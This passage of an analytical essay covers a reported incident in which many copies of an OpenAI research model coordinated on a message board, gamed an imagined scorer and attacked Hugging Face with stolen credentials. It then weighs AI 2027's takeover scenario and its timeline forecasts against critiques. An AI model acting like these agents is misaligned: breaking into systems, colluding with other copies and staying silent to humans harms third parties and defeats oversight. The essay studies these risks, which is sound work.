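Most of the agents recruited for this work either had little computing budget left or had already seen the secret code for their task. Those that had seen the code called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. One poisoned agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. Others urged it to, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

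That reasoning makes the sacrifice less impressive than it sounds, because an agent that expects to fail needs very little concern for others to give up its task. Suppose an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, producing three extra passes on average. An agent with an 80% chance of passing would have to value another agent's pass at more than 27% of its own before giving up its task made sense. For an agent that put its own chance at 2%, giving up would make sense even if it valued another agent's pass at only 1% of its own.

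Some cases fit less neatly. One agent promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the information would save hundreds. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators aren't certain that it did. A few agents that were about to finish also set up reporting scripts for the others, knowing that they would get nothing from the results themselves.

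However, the agent that invented these reporting scripts removed its own just before submitting, because it had decided that the script was too likely to make it fail and would give the others too little information. The agents cared about each other's success, or at least acted as if they did, but many of them kept weighing it against their own.

OpenAI's agents, like individual copies in AI 2027, accepted an early end when they thought it would help. But the scenario also requires the collective to try to preserve itself. The agents backed up their notes and passed on work when their budgets ran low. Both actions would help them beat the scorer, so neither shows that they valued the board's survival for its own sake.

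### How well they were organised

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a sprawling hierarchy with a new boss who gave out jobs across the swarm. One agent did take on that role. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and let it take over, and it then sent hundreds of assignments.

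But Wijk and colleagues estimate that these were only about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through others. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into what they called lanes. By then, this agent's share of assignments had fallen to about 5%. The board seems to have worked more like a large volunteer project with several busy organisers than a company with a chief executive.

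The agents developed rules for working together. An agent could call a hold on a shared file, claim ownership of a job, or veto a plan. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped replying and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

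At other times the rules had little effect. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had changed its files during a hold, and suspected a reckless or malicious culprit. Agents duplicated each other's work and raised false alarms. One admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. After this, at least 19 agents began to sign messages cryptographically, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

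This kind of distrust is a problem for the premise that copies are alike. Nearly all of these agents shared the same weights, yet an agent couldn't safely assume that a message came from whoever signed it, or that the sender knew what it was doing.

Agents did pass on habits through the board, which is one of the conditions for selection in daily work. The first agent to open a personal mailbox got no messages. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, and within about eight more hours others were copying it. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted its signature system. Agents using such a board can therefore build up a culture, even though each runs for only a few days and the weights stay the same.

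However, there is little sign of competition between groups. Another board started about five hours before the main one but soon had far fewer messages. The investigators don't suggest that this happened because the agents using it failed to protect it. Agents may have gone where they could get more help.

By 13 July the organisation had found no general way to satisfy the scorer it imagined. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, but they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

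### Agents that objected

The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it, though some may have stayed only briefly. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

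Wijk and colleagues found exceptions. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials.

A third agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board for consent or a veto. An agent called 38148C vetoed it, arguing that it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped the plan. 38148C was apparently also the agent whose discoveries had started the attack.

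None of the agents tried to tell a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. Some of these agents thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some agents posted their worries on the message board, as though it were the proper authority.

This weakens the case for relying on copies to report on each other. If the same weights make every copy equally reluctant to report, adding copies adds few informants. A reporting channel and clear instructions to use it might have made a difference, but the incident provides no evidence about that. The veto shows that a single objection could sometimes stop a plan, at least when an agent had asked for objections.

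### Copies that do ordinary work

The incident was unusual even among the agents that OpenAI started that week, since the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands running. The others didn't necessarily refuse to take part, because they may have had solvable tasks or never come across the board. But sharing weights with the agents on the board wasn't enough to make them part of a collective.

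Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts for their investigation, often with one copy managing a large hierarchy of others. The copies missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and one reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

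The copies also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, a copy failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively, though the investigators saw no evidence that this was deliberate. The tendency would still be a problem for a company that used copies to supervise copies, because they could excuse each other's conduct without agreeing to.

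Chen and colleagues' automated researchers also shared a forum, this time with permission, but their most common way of cheating didn't require help from other copies. A shared forum doesn't by itself make copies conspire. The automated researchers also had tasks they could make progress on, whereas many of the agents on OpenAI's board didn't.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They verified that their transcripts covered the vast majority of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

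The investigators had much less access to the causes of the behaviour. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They couldn't question the research model or run new experiments on it, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators paraphrased the rest. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

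They also warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. The message counts are fairly safe from this exaggeration, but the stories about loyalty and sacrifice are less so because the investigators often couldn't read enough of a transcript to check them.

After 13 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, but the investigation did not cover those break-ins. Patel attributes them to a third "civilization" of agents and finds them more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face.

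### An early collective, or a very stubborn test-taker

The attack could be an early form of what AI 2027 predicts. Copies of a model trained to persist and collaborate gathered resources, took on roles, handed work to successors and put a common project ahead of their own tasks. Nobody had told them to form an organisation. Most of them knew they were breaking the rules but carried on.

Another possibility is that the agents were just being persistent and would have stopped when the test ended. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models hadn't knowingly been hacking and were only completing a task. The first claim is wrong, since Wijk and colleagues later found strong evidence that agents often knew they were out of bounds. The second has held up better. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation, and 97 of the 100 agents in the sample wanted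 information about the scorer. The board's main organiser also seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no link to the programs in the test, though it may only have run out of time.

Persistence explains most of the evidence. The agents' apparent altruism is harder to explain this way, because an agent that cared only about its own test would have no reason to help others after its run had ended. But the others were taking the same test, so the agents may have come to care about passing it in general, or about any agent in the same position, without wanting power for the group.

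The behaviour also looks more like reward-seeking than like Agent-4's drives. The agents wanted a pass from a scorer they had largely imagined, rather than to do good security research or build a successor. In this they resemble Cotra's Alex, which tried to work out what its evaluators would reward. Cotra has called the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Her warning doesn't depend on the agents having had lasting aims. About 700 agents attacked a real company, and they may have done so only because they were determined to pass a test.

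No agent on the board discovered that the scorer would accept the codes. If the persistence account is right, proof of this should have led the agents to submit their answers and stop within hours. An agent stops running when it submits, so one that valued the collective for its own sake would have had a reason to hold back its answer and keep working.

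## Whether the forecast's dates, speed and method hold up

OpenAI's agents had less than a week to organise before the attack on Hugging Face. In AI 2027, the collective runs a company's research for months, and people struggle to react because the research moves so fast. According to two forecasts published with the story, this could happen by 2027. One estimates when AIs will take over the coding at an AI company, and the other how quickly AI will improve after that.

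### When AIs could take over the coding

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The AI doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments. In the story, OpenBrain's Agent-3 reaches this level in March 2027.

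Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method uses METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

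They disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's estimate was about a month and a half of working time, while Lifland's was ten years, partly to allow for the differences between METR's tasks and real work. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes just over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, that would take about 73 months, until spring 2031.

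The forecast reaches earlier dates by assuming that progress may speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may be a bigger step. With that speedup, Lifland's 16 doublings take about 37 months instead of 73. The model also assumes that AIs will speed up research well before they can replace the coders, which makes the date earlier still.

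Lifland puts more weight on the second method, *benchmarks and gaps*. It starts from the date when AIs match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that people get up to eight hours to do. It then adds time for what RE-Bench leaves out, such as month-long projects, huge codebases and work without automatic feedback.

Estimates of the feedback gap show how much these additions depend on judgement. Jurkovic thought the gap would take three months to close at the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland thought six, and professional forecasters from FutureSearch thought about 18. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. An agent that checks its score this often might do much worse on a project that nobody can score until the end.

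There may also be gaps that nobody has listed. *Comments on AI 2027* discusses the objection that people tend to discover new gaps once AIs have crossed the old ones. It concedes that people once thought chess would require general intelligence, but argues that with earlier tests it was usually clearer that AIs would still have a long way to go after passing them. Lifland allowed five and a half months for unlisted gaps, and FutureSearch allowed nearly 15.

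The gaps method gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. After the forecasters allowed for things outside the model, their medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033. FutureSearch's team explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that they added about a year because governments might intervene, companies might stumble, and the leading companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority.

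### Why faster workers still wait for chips

If a research project spends half its time on coding and the coding becomes instant, the project still takes half as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess that superhuman coders would speed up coding by a factor of about 100, but progress in AI methods by a factor of only about five. Much of the gain would come from wasting fewer chips. For example, the copies could check an experiment for bugs before it starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. In the story, Agent-3 speeds up progress slightly less, by a factor of four.

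The next milestone is a *superhuman AI researcher*, which also matches the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland put its multiplier at 25. Their calculation begins with a company whose researchers all suddenly work 30 times as fast but have no more chips than before, so each has a thirtieth as much computing power per week's worth of work.

To estimate how much this would hurt, they used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power, they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research needs more computing power, and guessed 22% for a thirtieth. The multiplier is then:

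30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

A workforce that is 30 times faster makes only about seven times as much progress. The forecast multiplies this by 3 because there would also be 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 because every worker would be as good as the company's best. It then roughly halves the result, a little over 50, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. The similarity that helps AI 2027's collective hold together therefore also makes it worse at research.

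A small change in the poll would have made a large difference. A similar extrapolation from the original 60% gives a first step of about 14 instead of 7, and one from 20%, the lowest answer anyone gave, gives about 3.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried two other methods. Multiplying the gains from all the separate ways that AI researchers could help gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 after some adjustments. Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised by how closely this matched their main result, but both estimates use the same guess of 2.5 for bringing everyone up to the level of the best, so they are not fully independent.

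The story gives Agent-4 a multiplier of 50, which puts it between the superhuman researcher and a *superintelligent AI researcher*. The latter is far better than any person at AI research and has an estimated multiplier of 250. The estimate for full superintelligence is 2,000.

The forecast depends on multipliers this large. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for the three steps from superhuman coder to superintelligence are about 4, 19 and 95 years if people do all the research with no extra chips. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that this adds up to well over a century, which the multipliers shorten to about one year. If the multiplier reached 25 and then stopped rising, the last two steps would take about four and a half years instead of nine months, giving OpenBrain's staff far longer to discover Agent-4's goals.

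Kokotajlo and Lifland account for Amdahl's law. They count an AI as a superhuman researcher only if it beats people at every part of the job, so no slow human step should remain. The main bottleneck left is waiting for experiments, and their estimate of that comes from the poll. They acknowledge how uncertain the result is, giving an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years for the last step without AI help.

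### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long examination of the timelines forecast and its code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects most strongly to the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take:

45 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>) months

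The answer stays below 45 however large *n* gets, so the curve passes every possible time horizon within 45 months, wherever it starts. As titotal notes, an AI could start with a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still get there before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

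A curve can be useful for a few years even if it later gives absurd answers, as titotal accepts, but there should be some reason to choose this curve over others. Lifland and Jurkovic's original model used exactly 10% in every simulation, although the date depends heavily on that number.

titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. Both sped up over time, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves based on different stories about AI progress put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal doesn't endorse any of the six, but they show how little the past data can settle.

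The critique also found several places where the write-up gave readers the wrong idea:

- The version of the model labelled "exponential" also sped up, because it included help from AI researchers.
- The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use the result. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand.
- A widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted time horizons didn't come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%.

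(titotal later withdrew a claim that the forecast had left the hand-entered dates out of its write-up, since they were in one of its tables.)

Another objection was that the model overstated how much AI already speeds up research. titotal ran the model's equations backwards and found that they implied AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made progress in methods only 3% to 30% faster.

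Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes, agreed that the graph was misleading and dropped one of their arguments for faster doublings. But they still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They said it wasn't feasible to test every part of the model against data if the model was to include all the factors they considered highly relevant. They also argued that doublings get easier, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed likely to be much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks.

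Other readers disagreed about how serious the faults were. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much more of the critique. Its author had already set the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero when experimenting with the code, because the curve looked suspicious.

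The critique weakens the forecast's precision more than its claim that 2027 was possible. Most of titotal's six curves also reach a superhuman coder within ten years, because they rest on the same assumptions that current trends continue and that METR measures the right thing. Lifland estimated that even without the built-in acceleration, the rest of his model would give more than a 10% chance of one by the end of 2027. That is high enough to worry about, but much too low to plan around 2027 as the expected date.

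### What the authors changed

Lifland had already revised both methods in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The time-horizon method's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the gaps method's from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change accounted better for diminishing returns, since improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

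In December 2025, the team replaced the timelines and takeoff models with a single new one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the superhuman coder around 2032 with Lifland's estimates, about five years later than the original time-horizon method. The five years come from four changes:

- about two years from expecting less help from AIs before they can replace human coders
- about one year from expecting slower growth in chips and research staff
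- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need
- about one year from other new estimates, mainly about time horizons

The original timelines model left out the shortage of computing power for experiments, although the takeoff model depended on that shortage. The largest correction was to the part of the model that titotal had tested by running it backwards. Lifland had replied in June that the speed-up looked reasonable to him, but that he hadn't had time to study the objection closely.

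Part of that correction came from a bug in the gaps model. If AI speeds up progress 1.1 times today and 8.5 times once there is a superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic meant the speedup at the halfway point to be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. The bug alone moved the model's median by about nine months.

The AI Futures Project says that these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. It was right to publish the correction, even though doing so made its own well-known date look less likely. But readers shouldn't put much trust in a median given to the month when fixing the equations can move the forecast by three to five years.

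The new model also predicts a slower takeoff. In the old one, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, once AIs do all the research and the only further gain comes from choosing better experiments, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Runaway progress would therefore require more chips or other improvements. Successive doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland's overall estimate was a 30% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance of doing so within three.

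### Where the dates stand

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in 2026. They now use a somewhat easier milestone, the *automated coder*, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their timelines were slightly shorter still, and they were somewhat more confident in them.

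| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025, Jurkovic's overall view | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025, Lifland's overall view | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| April 2025, FutureSearch's overall view | Superhuman coder | 2033 |
| May 2025, Lifland's revised gaps model | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| December 2025, new model with Lifland's estimates | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
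| December 2025, Kokotajlo's overall view | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Early 2026, Kokotajlo's overall view | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

The authors estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the story's pace, which fits these dates fairly well. In the story, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, 29 months after publication in April 2025. At 90% of that pace, it would arrive around December 2027, and at 70%, around September 2028. This assumes that reality stays behind by the same proportion, which is doubtful because the story speeds up sharply in 2027. If AIs help less with research than expected, the delay will grow.

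The accuracy of the early part of the story is also weak evidence for the later part. A forecaster can be right about how quickly AI learns to code and wrong about whether it comes to want chips for their own sake. The authors grade themselves on events that come before the adversarial collective in the story, which are easier to predict.

Kokotajlo is uneasy about how much the forecasts depend on METR's measurements. In December 2025 he wrote that he didn't know whether automating coding would require an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years. With his other estimates unchanged, a steady exponential trend put the automated coder in 2034, about five years later than the accelerating trend he preferred. With the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the steady trend gave 2030. He said he would rather extrapolate from good studies of how much AI speeds up programmers,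 if there were enough such studies.

Surveys of experts don't provide a firmer date. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. An AI that could do every task better than people could presumably do their jobs too, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. A combination of prediction markets and forecasting questions gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Kokotajlo's dates are early compared with the academics' estimates, but not compared with those of forecasters who bet or compete on such questions.

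### Whether everyone else could defend themselves

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that in AI 2027 the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Stronger defences would make OpenBrain's lead less dangerous. In the race ending, AI transforms industry from 2028, yet people are still helpless against a biological attack in 2030. Buterin expected the same progress to bring cleaner indoor air, earlier detection of diseases and better treatments. He also thought computer security might eventually favour the defender.

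The story partly answers this, because its American and Chinese governments rely on AIs that secretly cooperate. If those AIs design the defences, they can leave holes in them. For example, a disease-monitoring network that Agent-5 runs could fail to report an outbreak.

Buterin's objection is stronger for defences that don't require trusting an advanced AI. An air filter in a school keeps removing viruses whatever Agent-5's goals are, provided people installed it beforehand and can check that it works. Fitting filters to millions of buildings takes years, so this kind of defence also depends on the speed of takeoff. People might have time if the multiplier stayed at 25, but at AI 2027's pace they would have to start before they knew there was a threat.

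This makes the last step, from controlling a company to killing nearly everyone, harder than the story suggests, but it doesn't affect the argument that the copies would develop drives or take control of OpenBrain's research.

### What a long chain of events can show

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, doubted that the current kind of AI would become reliable enough by the forecast's dates. He also criticized its method, arguing that a story that depends on many uncertain events happening one after another is very unlikely to come true.

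The arithmetic is on his side. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is:

0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11

If the scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance, even though each step looks likely on its own. At 90% per step, the chance is still only 35%.

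Vivid details can make a prediction seem more likely, even though adding details can't make it so. "A large bank will fail next year after a trader hides his losses" gives a cause and is easier to picture than "A large bank will fail next year." But it can't be more likely, because whenever it comes true, the shorter prediction does too. The Oversight Committee's 6–4 vote in AI 2027 has much the same effect. It makes the meeting easy to imagine but gives no reason to think the meeting would happen.

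The forecasters reply that the story is only one branch among many. The copies could still gain control if the committee voted 7–3 or didn't exist. The chance of that outcome is the total across every branch that leads to it, so it could be much higher than the chance of the published story. For example, forty mutually exclusive stories with a 1% chance each would add up to 40%.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats 11% as the chance of an AI takeover. But it doesn't show that the total chance is high. That would require estimates for the other branches too, including those in which the drives never form, the copies stay obedient or OpenBrain notices in time. Readers of a long story can forget those branches, even if the writers kept them in mind.

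The authors also say that writing out a single branch exposes their assumptions, and titotal's critique supports this. Because the team had published its numbers and code, an outsider could find the curve that reached infinity and the fit that the simulation didn't use, but titotal could not have tested a vague warning that AI might soon do its own research.

Readers who never opened the code could assume that the models had generated the story. One commenter on the critique reported that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn otherwise. Kokotajlo answered that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. Keeping the dates after his own median had slipped to 2028 was reasonable for a story about what might happen, but the year in the title and the graphs behind the story made that choice riskier.

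One vivid future is less likely to dominate people's thinking when a forecast describes several contrasting ones. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress is gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control advanced AI. Each scenario has its own list of assumptions, so a reader can reject one scenario without rejecting the others.

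In one of them, *Plateau*, as in AI 2027, companies train agents with automatic graders, and the agents learn to trick the graders. In *Plateau*, this keeps the agents from mastering their tasks, and progress has stalled by late 2026. In 2027 the leading company gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and investors leave, but people go on using cheap, modest AI tools. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking.

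A reader can compare the two stories and look for evidence that favors one over the other, such as whether agents that cheat their graders still get better at long projects. But five scenarios are not a forecast, because a government deciding how much to spend on guarding against a hostile AI workforce would still have to judge how likely each one is.
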